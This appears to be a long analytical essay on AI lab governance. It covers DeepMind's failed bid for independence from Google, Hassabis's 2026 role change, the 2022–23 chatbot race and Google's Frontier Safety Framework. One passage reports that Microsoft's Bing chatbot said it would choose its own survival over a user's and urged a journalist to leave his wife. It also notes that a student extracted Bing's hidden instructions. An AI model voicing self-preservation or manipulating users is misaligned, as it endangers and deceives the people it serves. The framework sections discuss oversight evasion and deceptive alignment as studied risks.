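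Pichai's objection suggests that Google refused the plan because it did not want to share control of a technology that its other businesses needed. A sudden fear of falling behind cannot explain the refusal, which came about 19 months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, when DeepMind was widely regarded as one of the strongest AI laboratories in the world. Google may still have had future rivals in mind, but it would have had reason to keep control of DeepMind even without them.

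Concern about shareholders does not explain the refusal very well either. Page and Brin held a majority of Alphabet's votes at the time, and the proposals for shared oversight would have let Alphabet keep its shares in the laboratory. Still, giving a valuable laboratory to a company without shares would have been harder to justify to shareholders than turning down a single contract.

### The merger with Google Brain

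In April 2023, as Google hurried to respond to ChatGPT, Pichai merged DeepMind with Google Brain, the company's other main AI laboratory. DeepMind had previously operated as a separate company inside Alphabet, according to Nilay Patel's introduction to a 2023 Verge interview with Hassabis. The merger brought it into Google itself and ended the founders' long attempt to make it more independent of Google.

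Hassabis nevertheless took charge of a larger team and gained more say over Google's AI policy and strategy, according to ITPro's *Demis Hassabis*. He also introduced a method he had learned in the video game industry, using "strike teams" of researchers who work on one codebase toward a defined goal. According to TBPN Digest's *Sebastian Mallaby on 'The Infinity Machine'* (2026), this helped Google's Gemini models outrank OpenAI's on benchmarks within two and a half years.

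DeepMind lost much of its freedom to ignore Google's commercial needs. Around 2019 Hassabis had reportedly declined OpenAI's offer of a joint venture on advanced AI. He also surprised colleagues by giving little priority to a project to use AI in financial trading, even though it had led to exploratory talks with the asset manager BlackRock. Both decisions may have reflected his taste for science more than ethical concern, but they show he could pass up business opportunities. Once he was responsible for Gemini, which Google was building into its main products, a decision to wait would affect much of the company.

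The merger also made the 2014 ban on military use harder to apply. While DeepMind was separate, people could usually say which technology came from it, but the merged laboratory built Gemini with researchers, code and computing power from both sides. In April 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks for any lawful purpose. Neither company has published the wording of the sale terms, so it is unclear whether the agreement broke them, but it plainly conflicts with the ban's reported purpose.

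For some time, Hassabis seemed to benefit from trading independence for influence. After a Gemini image generator embarrassed Google in 2024, he demanded and won more control, according to *Google moved its AI power to California. Kavukcuoglu now holds it* (Constantin, 2026). In late 2025, Gemini 3 outperformed rival models and OpenAI declared its own internal emergency, according to *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026).

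### Two accounts of Hassabis's move

The lead did not last. Google presented Gemini 3.5 Pro in May 2026 and promised to release it the next month, but missed that date and another in mid-July. Three DeepMind engineers told Nolan that the company had failed to prioritize AI coding abilities. One of them dated the mistake to the summer of 2025, when Google was focused on protecting its search traffic and beating OpenAI at chat. By their account, the release was delayed because Google had misjudged what customers would want, not because it was being cautious.

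On August 5 Hassabis became chair, and Kavukcuoglu, who had been at DeepMind for 13 years, took over the laboratory under Pichai. His responsibilities include Gemini, frontier AI research and the Gemini app teams.

Google and Hassabis present the move as his own choice. In staff messages that Google published as *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, Hassabis wrote that he wanted "time and space to focus on the big picture" as human-level AI came close, and Pichai wrote that the two had long been discussing such a role. *Demis Hassabis was shifting away from DeepMind CEO duties for a year* (Albergotti, 2026) supports this account, citing two people familiar with Hassabis's thinking who said that nobody had forced him out. He had been passing work on Gemini to Kavukcuoglu for at least a year, and got little satisfaction from being a technology executive.

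The other account is that Google took back control because its models had fallen behind. One engineer told Nolan that the company had been slowly moving reporting lines away from Hassabis, and that Google usually responds to serious underperformance with a large reorganization. Others complained that Hassabis was rarely seen around the Gemini teams, while Brin, who had come out of retirement to help, was closely involved. Google replied that Hassabis was often in the London office and regularly visited California. Dan Shipper, who runs the AI subscription service Every, wrote that Google needed to catch up on coding but that Hassabis cared more about other lines of research. His post appears in Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026).

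The accounts do not necessarily conflict, since Hassabis may have grown tired of the job while Google was growing impatient with the results. Both have Kavukcuoglu taking over Gemini well before the announcement. Albergotti's sources are the best evidence that Hassabis went willingly, although people close to an executive have reason to describe a departure kindly. The engineers could see the reporting lines change, but were probably not present when Pichai and Hassabis discussed the change. The timing fits the second account somewhat better, since a company would not normally choose to lose its laboratory's chief executive and its chief scientist on the same day, during a delayed release. Google says the two moves were unconnected and did not attribute the change to the delays.

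The change came amid pressure to go faster. Pichai told staff in the same message, "We have to accelerate all this work." A Google executive told Albergotti that people at the company expected the change to speed up AI development. Alphabet's investment in data centers and equipment had also just pushed its free cash flow, the cash left after such spending, below zero for the first time since it went public in 2004. Spending this much may make even a very rich parent company less patient.

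Accounts differ on how much independence DeepMind has lost. Three engineers told Nolan that power was moving from London to Google's headquarters in Mountain View, California, and that DeepMind was losing some of its separate identity. Google denied this and said much of the leadership would stay in London and the laboratory would keep its research autonomy. Kavukcuoglu had moved to Mountain View within the past year, and oversight of Gemini had moved with him, according to Constantin.

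Google has since released Gemini 4, which is among the strongest public models. The model was already in development when Hassabis stepped aside, so its performance is weak evidence of whether the new structure works better.

### Jeff Dean and Discovery Loop

Jeff Dean, by contrast, chose to leave Google, which announced his departure the same day. He co-founded Discovery Loop, a public benefit corporation that aims to automate research in machine learning, science and engineering, with Sanjay Ghemawat, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le, all prominent Google researchers. Dean wanted more freedom from financial priorities than a public company allows, which is close to the argument DeepMind's founders had made for independence.

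But Dean did not say that Google had stopped him from being careful, and a company with more freedom can use it to move faster. Automating AI research may also speed up competition at the frontier. Nor is Discovery Loop fully separate from Google. Alphabet is a founding investor and supplies computing power, and Pichai told staff that it will also collaborate with Discovery Loop on a framework for machine learning research. The founders have not published how they will divide votes and board seats.

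### Influence without formal powers

According to Mallaby, Hassabis has come to believe that influence from inside a company does more for safety than formal structures. His experience supports this view. The first board met once, and years of negotiation over the second produced nothing, while the merger put him in charge of Google's most important AI models. Formal structures also disappointed at OpenAI, where the nonprofit board dismissed Altman in November 2023, but he returned within days after most of the staff threatened to leave.

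His view is also convenient for someone who stayed after losing the argument. Google never agreed to create a board with real authority, so DeepMind's experience does not show that one would have failed. The 2015 board had unclear powers and a member who was about to start a competitor. A nine-member board with a vote on military uses might have approved the Pentagon contract, but Alphabet would first have needed the support of at least two of the outside members, assuming nobody from DeepMind sided with it.

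Personal influence also tends to weaken when a company most needs restraint. Hassabis's authority inside Google grew as Gemini improved, and he gave up control of Gemini when it had fallen behind. If his authority was tied to Gemini's performance, as the engineers believe, an executive has the most room to argue for caution when the company is ahead. Once it falls behind, the need to catch up makes caution harder to justify, and the executive has less standing to insist on it. A board with fixed powers would face the same commercial pressure, but it would keep its vote even if a model were late.

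Hassabis may still have considerable influence. He wrote that he would work closely with Pichai on strategy for artificial general intelligence, and without a product to run he may be able to speak more freely about its risks. But both men said he would advise the laboratory's leaders, and neither mentioned any power to delay a release or refuse a customer. *Book review*, a post about Mallaby's biography on the forum LessWrong, describes an older tension between Hassabis's view of himself as a pure scientist and his wish to play a pivotal part in how humanity deals with advanced AI. The new job may suit him better as a scientist, because Kavukcuoglu and Pichai now make the main decisions about Gemini.

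Employees with less standing have found it even harder to change Google's course from inside. Alex Turner, who worked on AI safety at DeepMind for more than two years, resigned in June 2026 over the Pentagon contract, after months of internal advocacy that included trying to win Dean's support. In May, a group of DeepMind's London staff had begun campaigning for a union. Google declined to recognize it voluntarily but offered talks through Acas, Britain's conciliation service. Nolan reports that by August the two sides disagreed about which employees the union should represent.

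## The chatbot race of 2022 and 2023: Google, OpenAI and Microsoft

Some Google employees failed to change the company's course because they wanted it to take more risk. From 2020, a group of its researchers had a chatbot that they thought could change how people search the internet, but executives repeatedly refused to release it. Google announced a public chatbot less than ten weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT.

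### Meena and LaMDA

Daniel De Freitas, an engineer at YouTube, began the chatbot as a side project around 2018. Google first described it in a research paper in January 2020, under the name Meena. The team wanted to offer the public at least a limited version, but Google's leaders refused. Gaurav Nemade, a former product manager on the project, said this was because the chatbot did not meet the safety and fairness standards in the company's AI principles, according to Fox Business' *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*, a *Wall Street Journal* report from March 2023. Google said only that the chatbot had gone through many reviews, which had ruled out wider releases for various reasons.

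Noam Shazeer joined the project, and the team renamed the chatbot LaMDA. Shazeer was one of the inventors of the transformer, the design behind modern language models. He and De Freitas tried to get LaMDA into Google Assistant, which more than 500 million people used every month. The Assistant team experimented with it, but executives stopped short of a public demonstration. In May 2021 Pichai played recordings at Google's annual conference in which LaMDA answered questions as if it were Pluto and then a paper airplane. Pichai personally asked De Freitas and Shazeer to stay at Google but did not promise to release their chatbot, and they left later that year to found a start-up, Character.

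Google had some reason to think the technology was not ready. Tools built on LaMDA sometimes recommended restaurants that did not exist. Staff also remembered Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released in 2016 and withdrew within a day because users had provoked it into supporting Hitler. Blake Lemoine, an engineer who had come to believe that LaMDA was sentient, said Google considered releasing a version of it in May 2022 but dropped the idea when his claims caused controversy inside the company. Google later fired him and said his concerns had no merit. In August 2022, it let the public try a restricted version of LaMDA through an app called AI Test Kitchen.

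### The dispute over Timnit Gebru's paper

Google was less open to criticism of language models from its own researchers. In 2020 Timnit Gebru, who helped lead its Ethical AI team, wrote *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* with the linguist Emily Bender and others. The paper warned that large language models use a great deal of energy, pick up prejudices from more text than anyone can check, and produce fluent output that readers may mistake for understanding. Google asked Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove its employees' names. She said she would do so if Google met certain conditions, including telling her who had objected, and that otherwise she would agree on a date to leave. Google ended her employment immediately.

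Gebru maintains that Google fired her for refusing to retract the paper and then complaining about it in an email to colleagues. Google maintains that she resigned, and said the research was not rigorous enough. Jeff Dean, then Google's head of research, wrote that the paper ignored recent work on making models more efficient and less biased. More than 2,000 Google employees signed a letter of protest, and in May 2021 the company promised to double the size of its AI ethics group.

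Google was already keeping its own chatbot from the public, partly because of worries like those in the paper. The dispute therefore suggests that its executives wanted to judge the seriousness of the risks privately, but it does not show that they dismissed them. Gebru later said that people who warned of harm at Google had never had real power. "If we were lucky, we'd get invited to a meeting," she told the *Washington Post* in a report that The Philadelphia Inquirer also ran as *Big Tech was moving cautiously on AI. Then came ChatGPT* (2023). In her view, Google held back because it had no strong business reason to risk its reputation. Gebru was not a neutral observer, but if she was right, Google was likely to abandon its caution as soon as it had such a reason.

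### Who could have released a chatbot first

By the autumn of 2022 several companies had a chatbot that worked.

| Chatbot | Company | Early evidence that it worked | Public access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meena, later LaMDA | Google | Research paper, January 2020 | Restricted demo in August 2022; basis of Bard, which opened in March 2023 |
| BlenderBot 3 | Meta | Its public release | August 2022 |
| Claude | Anthropic | First version trained in spring 2022 | March 2023 |
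| ChatGPT | OpenAI | Similar models already on sale to developers | November 2022 |
| Bing chat | Microsoft, using OpenAI's technology | Tests in India in 2022 | Waiting list from February 2023, open to all from May |

Meta released its chatbot, BlenderBot, three months before ChatGPT, but it attracted little interest. Meta's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, said BlenderBot was boring because Meta had made it safe. For example, it would change the subject if a user brought up religion.

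Anthropic decided to use the first Claude for safety research instead of releasing it. According to Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), the company did not want to speed up progress in AI capabilities, and it began to offer Claude after the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. Its researchers had described a working assistant in an April 2022 paper, so it could probably have launched one that year, though it might have struggled to serve millions of users. The evidence for this motive is mostly Anthropic's own account. Helen Toner, then a member of OpenAI's board, found the explanation credible. In an October 2023 paper, she and her co-authors treated the delay as a costly signal, an action that reveals a company's intentions because the company gives something up by taking it.

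At one point OpenAI officials also considered waiting until March 2023 to launch a chat assistant together with the company's larger model, GPT-4, according to four people cited in a feature that Inside Retail carried. But in mid-November 2022, rumors about Anthropic's project prompted Sam Altman to act. Mallaby's biography of Hassabis gives a similar account and adds that the rumor was false. Anthropic had a chatbot but was not about to release it.

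If these accounts are right, Anthropic's restraint did not slow the race, because OpenAI did not know about it. The episode fits Fudenberg and Koh's finding that restraint is harder when companies can hide their best models from each other. Anthropic might have done more to slow the race by announcing that it would keep Claude private for a set period, if Altman had believed it.

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, and described it as a research preview. The launch was so low-key that many employees, including some who worked on safety, did not notice it, according to an *Atlantic* article that Willison (2023) quotes. Staff bet on how many people would use ChatGPT in its first week, and the highest guess was 100,000. It had a million users within five days. OpenAI's nonprofit board had the legal power to stop the release, but Toner said in 2024 that the board had learned of the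 launch from Twitter.

### Google's "code red" and Bard

At a Google staff meeting in December, one of the most popular questions was whether the company had missed an opportunity. Pichai and Dean replied that Google had similar technology but that a mistake would do it more harm, because people have to be able to trust its answers, according to Newsio (2022). CNBC reported that Dean told employees "reputational risk" made Google move more conservatively than a small start-up.

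That caution was already weakening by December 21, when Google's management had declared a "code red" and Pichai had moved teams onto AI products, according to Business Insider's *Google's management has reportedly issued a 'code red'* (2022), which cites the *New York Times*. Larry Page and Sergey Brin, who had left their management jobs in 2019, met executives to discuss ChatGPT. Google hoped to launch more than 20 products in 2023, according to Kowatek's *Fearing ChatGPT, Google enlists founders Brin and Page in AI fight*. The company also proposed a "green lane" to shorten its reviews of possible harms. Google has not disclosed how much time this saved or which checks it affected.

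Pichai announced Bard, a chatbot based on LaMDA, on February 6, 2023, one day before Microsoft presented its new version of Bing. In an advertisement, Bard wrongly credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the first picture of a planet outside the solar system. Astronomers had taken one in 2004 with a telescope in Chile. Reuters reported the mistake on February 8, and Alphabet's shares fell by almost 8 percent that day, cutting its value by about $100 billion. A Google presentation in Paris that morning had also disappointed investors, so the mistake may not explain the whole fall.

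Google's staff found more serious faults before Bard opened to the public on March 21. One employee called it "a pathological liar", and another warned that its answers about scuba diving could lead to serious injury or death. The Week's *AI* summarizes a Bloomberg investigation, which found that Jen Gennai, the head of Google's responsible innovation group, had overruled members of her team who judged that Bard could cause harm. Gennai told Bloomberg that the decision was not hers alone. She said she had added to the reviewers' list of risks and passed it to senior leaders, who approved a limited, experimental launch. Bloomberg and Gennai agree that Google went ahead after reviewers had warned of harm, so new tests showing that the chatbot was safer than Google had feared cannot explain why the company dropped its caution.

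### Microsoft's Bing chatbot

Microsoft had backed OpenAI partly because it feared Google. In 2019 its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, warned Satya Nadella and Bill Gates about how good Google's AI had become, according to ITPro's *Internal emails reveal the fear that prompted Microsoft's OpenAI investment*. Microsoft invested its first $1 billion in OpenAI that July. Google had kept its chatbot private, but its lead in research still pushed Microsoft into funding a rival laboratory. "I want people to know that we made them dance," Nadella said of Google in an interview with The Verge in February 2023.

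The new Bing ran on a version of GPT-4 five weeks before OpenAI released that model under its own name. Some users had long, disturbing conversations with it. When Marvin von Hagen, a student who had published its hidden instructions, asked what it thought of him, it replied that it would probably choose its own survival over his. In a two-hour exchange with Kevin Roose of the *New York Times*, the chatbot said it loved him and urged him to leave his wife. On February 17, the day after his article appeared online, Microsoft limited users to five questions per conversation and 50 per day. It began to loosen these limits the following week.

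Microsoft also dismissed the remaining members of its ethics and society team that March. The team had helped designers apply the company's AI principles to products. Zoë Schiffer and Casey Newton reported in the newsletter *Platformer* that it had about 30 members in 2020 and seven after a reorganization in October 2022. In a recording from that time, a Microsoft vice president told staff that Scott and Nadella were pressing hard to get OpenAI's models to customers quickly. The biggest cut came before ChatGPT's release, so it cannot have been a response to the chatbot's success, but haste seems to have been part of the reason. Microsoft kept a separate Office of Responsible AI, which writes its internal rules, and said that it had increased the total number of people working on responsible AI.

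Another safeguard failed before Bing's launch. Microsoft and OpenAI had set up a joint safety board with a formal right to approve major releases, a right DeepMind's founders never won at Google. In June 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Roose that Microsoft had tested an unreleased version of GPT-4 in India in 2022 without the board's approval. Microsoft at first denied that the tests had used the model. It later confirmed that Bing had run small trials with an early version of GPT-4 and that the board had approved them only afterward.

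Ownership does not predict who waited to release a chatbot in this episode. Google and Microsoft were both huge listed companies, but only Google held back, even though Microsoft had reason to be careful after its experience with Tay. Among the laboratories without a parent company, Anthropic held back and OpenAI did not.

Google had more to lose from chatbots than Microsoft did, which explains more of the difference between the two companies. Advertising, mainly on search, brought in most of Alphabet's $283 billion in revenue in 2022, while Bing had only a few percent of the search market. A chatbot that replaced a page of links and advertisements with one answer threatened Google's main business but gave Microsoft a chance to win customers. The replacement effect would predict this difference, but it does not explain why Anthropic waited, because Anthropic had no established product to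 protect.

### Whether Google's caution was ethical

Google's motives became an issue in October 2023, during the US Justice Department's court case accusing it of illegally protecting its search monopoly. Prabhakar Raghavan, who ran Google's search business, testified that the company had not thought it responsible to release the technology to users because of "concerns about factuality and toxicity". The government argued that Google had delayed for fear of losing its monopoly, and that its speed after Microsoft's move showed it could have acted earlier. Alba and Nylen (2023), in *Google and the government agree that it hid its AI dominance*, point out that proof of a deliberate delay would have helped the government show harm to consumers. Google had an equally strong reason to deny it. In August 2024 the judge ruled that Google had illegally maintained its monopoly, but he based this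 on its payments to be the default search engine, so the ruling did not settle why Google had held back its chatbot.

Suleyman took the government's view. "It's not that they were cautious," he said in *Google shared AI knowledge with the world until ChatGPT caught up*, a *Washington Post* story from May 2023. He thought Google did not want to undermine its existing revenue and business models. Suleyman had worked on LaMDA after moving from DeepMind to Google, but by the time of the story he was running Inflection, a start-up with a competing chatbot.

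Other employees described a mixture of reasons for Google's caution. For years they had sent memos proposing to add chat to search, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. They knew that a single answer would leave less space for advertisements, but they also thought Google had good reasons to go slowly. It might be liable for harmful or plagiarized answers, and some staff were uneasy about one company telling people what was true. Some were frustrated because they thought that fear of bad publicity kept good research from becoming a product.

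The commercial motive is a better explanation for Google's reluctance to change search than for its refusal to release Meena in 2020. The team was willing to settle for a small public demonstration, which would have taken very few searches away from Google. Worries about offensive or biased answers are a more likely reason for the refusal. But those worries were partly commercial too, since an offensive chatbot could have damaged a brand that depends on trust.

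After ChatGPT's release, waiting became riskier for Google, and releasing something imperfect probably became less risky. One Google employee thought the public gave OpenAI more leeway because it was newer and had "fewer sins to pay for". Once millions of people had tried an unreliable chatbot and enjoyed it, Google could expect more tolerance for its own. Google said that it often reassesses the conditions for a release, and that it wanted testers to have Bard even if it was not perfect because there was so much excitement. But bad advice about scuba diving, for example, was as dangerous as before, so if harm to users had been Google's main concern, it would have had nearly as much reason to wait in March 2023 as a year earlier.

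Google may well have been sincere about safety and still given it up quickly. Its AI principles left executives to decide what counted as safe enough, and nobody outside management could hold them to an earlier decision. Mallaby reports that Hassabis told him a few months after ChatGPT's release, "This is wartime." Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain in the same period.

Google remained somewhat cautious. In October 2023, it still limited its AI search feature to people in three countries who had chosen to turn it on. But this limit also protected its advertising, so it is weak evidence of ethical restraint.

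Companies without an old business to defend also speed up when they fall behind. In December 2025, OpenAI declared its own "code red" over Gemini 3. In a memo, Altman promised staff a new reasoning model the following week, according to Goldman (2025).

### The argument for releasing early

OpenAI and its defenders argue that companies can discover many of an AI system's harms only by letting people use it, and that it is better to do this while the systems are weak. The chatbots of 2022 could write false or offensive text, but they could not do much on their own. If companies had kept improving them in secret, people might first have used a far more capable system, with less time to learn its faults. Developers could already buy access to models much like the one behind ChatGPT, so OpenAI's staff could reasonably think the launch added little new risk.

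Public use also improves the product. Mark Riedl, a computing professor at Georgia Tech, believed in early 2023 that OpenAI's advantage came from training its models on two years of user feedback. He thought ChatGPT's underlying technology was not necessarily better than Google's or Meta's.

The Bing chatbot supports this argument less than it first seems to. Kevin Scott told Roose that it would have been impossible to discover such problems in the laboratory, and Microsoft said that very long conversations had confused the model. But in November 2022, more than two months before the launch, a user in India had complained on a Microsoft support forum that the chatbot, then called Sydney, was rude and told people they were wrong. Early release makes systems safer only if the company reads such complaints and is willing to delay the next step because of them, which is difficult when it is trying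 to beat a competitor to market.

The argument also leaves out the effect on rivals. A small trial can reveal many of the same faults without alarming the rest of the industry. ChatGPT exposed hidden problems, but its success also led Google to shorten its reviews and release Bard despite its own reviewers' warnings. OpenAI's staff probably did not foresee this, since they expected a small audience. Whether the benefit of early testing outweighed the acceleration depends largely on how much dangerous capability the extra speed has brought forward, which nobody has measured convincingly.

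### Microsoft's own frontier models

Microsoft entered the chatbot race with OpenAI's models, and for years it could not build equivalents of its own. According to Fortune (2025), its agreement with OpenAI barred it from pursuing artificial general intelligence independently and limited the size of the models it could train. The contract limited Microsoft's pace more strictly than any of its ethical commitments did. New terms removed the restriction in autumn 2025, and in November Suleyman, who had joined Microsoft in 2024 to run its consumer AI business, announced a superintelligence team.

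Suleyman promised a "humanist superintelligence" that would always serve people. Microsoft AI's *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* describes systems that work on particular problems, tend to be limited to one field, and do not have "high degrees of autonomy". Suleyman had been among the DeepMind founders who wanted a board with power over Google, but no outside body can enforce his promise at Microsoft.

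The promise is also hard to test, because it does not specify how much autonomy is too much. Microsoft's safety framework is more concrete. The first version, from February 2025, committed the company to pausing development and deployment if it found a risk that it could not sufficiently reduce. The current version, Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), covers capabilities that could pose large-scale threats to national security or public safety, and leaves other risks to the company's general rules. Microsoft has since rewritten those rules and strengthened its pre-release reviews, according to its *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026). In September 2026 it opened a public consultation on a code of conduct for its models.

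Microsoft's models have improved quickly. In June 2026 it released seven, including MAI-Thinking-1, a medium-sized reasoning model trained without copying the outputs of other companies' models. In *Building a hill-climbing machine*, Suleyman (2026) wrote that testers preferred MAI-Thinking-1 to Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 in blind comparisons. He also promised a rapid increase in computing power over the following year. By August Ali Farhadi, who previously led the Allen Institute for AI, was running the superintelligence team. According to Foley (2026), in *Microsoft 2.5*, he described its long-term mission as self-sufficiency.

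In October Microsoft announced MAI-Base-2, a base model, which has finished the first and most expensive stage of training but needs more work before it becomes a product. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, and uses 80 billion of them at a time. Suleyman told staff that it outperformed the base model behind OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and used a quarter of the computing power, according to 凤凰网's *微软AI负责人* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Business Insider report. Microsoft made the comparison privately, using confidential information about OpenAI's models. It still sells those models to cloud customers and uses them in its own products, and its stake in OpenAI may be worth more than $100 billion.

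Microsoft released seven more models on November 17. Microsoft AI's *Seven new world class models at scalable price-performance* (2026) advertises them mainly on cost. MAI Code 2, for example, reaches 98 percent of the coding quality of OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol for about 40 percent of the price. The company tells customers that lower prices will let them run agents around the clock on real engineering work. This does not clearly break the promise to limit autonomy, because a coding agent can work for days within a narrow task, but it shows how much the promise permits. So far Microsoft has mostly sold cheaper alternatives to its rivals' best models, and it has not announced that it is holding back a more capable model for safety reasons.

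## Google's safety rules and safety reports for Gemini

When Google launched Bard in 2023 despite its reviewers' warnings, it had no published test for deciding when a model was too dangerous to release. In May 2024 it adopted one, the Frontier Safety Framework, becoming the third frontier developer to have such a framework, after Anthropic and OpenAI. Outsiders can now compare what Google does with what it promised. But people inside the company still make the decisions, and the framework lets them consider how careful Google's rivals are.

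### How the framework works

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is based on five "critical capability levels", the points at which a model without extra safeguards could help cause severe harm. Google sets each level by working out how a model might cause such harm and the minimum abilities it would need. The current version of the framework, 3.1, dates from April 17, 2026.

Three of the levels concern misuse: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, help with major cyberattacks, and large-scale manipulation of people's beliefs and behavior. The other two concern AI research. A model reaches the first when its use has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past. It reaches the second when it could do all the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at about the same cost.

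Version 3.1 also has two lower "tracked capability levels" for harm that would be significant but not severe. One covers the same weapons. A model reaches the other when it can understand its situation and avoid oversight so well that Google cannot rule out a serious loss of human control.

Google tests for these abilities with "early warning evaluations" before it first releases a new frontier model outside the company. Testers try to give the model suitable tools and computing power, because a test without them would miss what a determined user could get the model to do. Google also sets an alert threshold a little below each critical level, to catch models that might reach that level before the next round of tests.

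When a model crosses an alert threshold, Google assesses it more closely and prepares a response plan. The plan usually adds safeguards, but Google can instead move the threshold if it judges the risk acceptable and the critical level still far off. Google can exempt a small trial with trusted testers from the full assessment, and it reassesses a new version only if it finds important new abilities that could undermine its earlier judgment.

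Once a model reaches a critical level, Google requires two sets of safeguards. Security measures protect the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, from theft or tampering. Deployment measures, such as monitoring and identity checks, limit what people can do with the model. Google must also write a safety case, a reasoned argument that the remaining risk is acceptable.

Google requires deployment measures for the misuse levels only before an outside release. Its staff may develop and use the model without them because Google considers background checks and access limits enough to deal with misuse by insiders. For the AI research levels, the measures also apply to high-risk uses inside Google, because a model that speeds up AI research could cause harm without being released.

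Google's rules leave release decisions to "the appropriate governance function". Their single paragraph on governance mentions legal, compliance and safety reviews, but it names no committee or official and gives no outsider a vote. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an independent review, welcomed the tracked levels and stronger security but found the governance section thin and external accountability limited. DeepMind's founders had wanted a board that could outvote Alphabet, but under these rules Pichai would presumably settle a dispute over a release.

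### What each revision changed

According to AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* covered autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine learning research. In February 2025, version 2.0 added deceptive alignment, the risk that a model will pursue unwanted goals while hiding them from its developers. In September 2025, version 3.0 added a level for harmful manipulation.

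Google DeepMind (2025) also said that version 3.0 "sharpened" the definitions of critical levels to identify the threats that most needed strict rules. This can loosen a rule, because fewer models may trigger it. The lower, tracked levels in version 3.1 partly make up for this, but they cover only weapons and loss of control, not cyberattacks or manipulation. Version 3.1 also raised the recommended security for the three misuse levels, with measures against insiders and well-resourced criminal groups.

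Google has dropped some of the framework's firmer promises. Under version 1.0, Google aimed to repeat the tests whenever the effective computing power behind its models had grown sixfold, and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning. The current version leaves the timing largely to Google's judgment. The first version also mentioned pausing deployment or development if safeguards were not ready, while the current one sets conditions for both but does not mention a pause. Version 2.0 named internal councils, including an AGI Safety Council, that could approve a response plan, but version 3.1 names none. The framework now covers more dangers in more detail, but it commits Google to fewer specific actions that an outsider could check.

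### Safeguards that depend on rivals

Several clauses tie Google's safeguards to what other developers do. In the introduction, Google writes that some of its measures would protect society "only if all relevant organizations provide similar levels of protection". For the most advanced AI research level, it recommends very strong security but says this "must be taken on by the frontier AI field as a whole".

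Two other clauses affect decisions more directly. When Google judges whether a model is too open to misuse, it may consider what is already on the market. It reasons that if rivals' public models are as capable and have few safeguards, "the marginal risk added by our external deployment is likely low". It may also accept weaker security than it recommends if its measures match or exceed those that protect comparable models.

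The reasoning is sound for a single release. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rival's model has already created a 5 percent yearly chance of a severe attack, and that releasing Google's model would raise it to 5.2 percent. Google would prevent only the extra 0.2 percentage points by holding its model back. But if every company reasons this way, each can blame the others for the 5 percent, and nobody is responsible for it. The first company to release a model with weak safeguards lowers the standard for all later releases.

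The clause therefore requires the most of Google when it is ahead. When it is behind, a rival is more likely to be selling a model with similar abilities already, so Google can more easily conclude that its own release adds little danger. The framework thus lets Google be less cautious when it is late, even if nobody at the company decides to lower safety standards.

This is a weak form of conditional commitment, since Google may take rivals into account but does not have to. In version 2.0, Google went further and warned that its adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. Version 3.1 no longer contains that warning. Google also omits the comparison with rivals' models from the factors it lists for deployment risks from AI research and loss of control, although the comparison of security levels still applies there.

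### The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on March 25, 2025, and described it as the company's most capable model yet. Four days later, before publishing a model card, Google began offering the model to all users of the free Gemini app because it wanted to get the model into more people's hands "asap".

Fortune (2025) and other critics thought this broke two promises. In July 2023 Google had told the White House that it would publish reports on significant new models. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, it joined other developers in promising to assess severe risks before deployment, to be open about how it did so, and to explain what part, if any, governments and other outsiders played in the assessment.

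Google replied that the model was an "experimental" release. Tulsee Doshi, the head of product for Gemini, told TechCrunch on April 3 that Google had already tested the model for safety and would publish a model card when it was ready for general use. PauseAI, a group that campaigns to pause AI development, reports in its timeline *Open Letter Background Information* that Google did not answer Fortune's direct questions about whether the UK government's AI Security Institute had taken part in the tests.

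Google published its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) on April 16, 22 days after the model's release. It described the model, its known limitations and its general safety performance, but Google left the tests for dangerous capabilities to a later report. The card did not mention outside testers. Kevin Bankston, an AI governance expert at the Center for Democracy and Technology, called it meager. Google told Fortune that it would publish a fuller safety report once per model family. Bankston objected that versions specialized for tasks such as coding or cybersecurity can behave very differently from the original model.

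On April 28 Google added the results of its dangerous-capability tests to the model card and mentioned external testers without naming them. By May 9 it had removed a promise to publish regular, separate reports on such tests, perhaps because the card now included results. Google published the full technical report on June 17, when the model left preview. The report showed that the model had crossed the alert threshold for helping with cyberattacks but had not reached the critical level.

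In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter, organized by PauseAI, that accused Google of breaking the Seoul commitments. They argued that a model counts as deployed once the public can use it, whatever the company calls the release. They also asked Google to set a timetable for future safety reports and to name the outsiders who test each model. Google DeepMind told *TIME* it was honoring its commitments and that the UK institute and three private testing companies had tested the model. But it said it had given the institute access only after the March 25 release.

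Google could partly defend itself because neither promise set a deadline for publication, and the Seoul text did not require government testing. The "experimental" label is a weaker defense, since a trial open to every free user is not limited. Google's own definitions now support the lawmakers on this point. Version 3.1 of its framework counts any release outside the company as an external deployment and reserves the "low-risk" category for small, private releases. However, it still sets no deadline for publishing a model card.

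Google's rivals also disclosed little about safety that month. OpenAI declined to publish a safety report for GPT-4.1 because it did not class the model as frontier, and Meta's model card for Llama 4 was about as short as Google's. The companies may have been copying one another, or they may have had the same reason to hurry.

### Reports for later Gemini models

Google has since published more, and sooner.

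| Model | First release | Safety documents | Dangers tested | Outside testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 25, 2025 | Card after 22 days; dangerous-capability results after 34 | Weapons, cyberattacks, AI research, deceptive alignment | UK institute had access only after release |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 18, 2025 | Card the same day; framework report the same month | As above, plus manipulation | UK institute and private companies had early access |
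| Gemini 3.5 Pro | Not yet released on August 5, 2026 | No release to measure from at that date | | |
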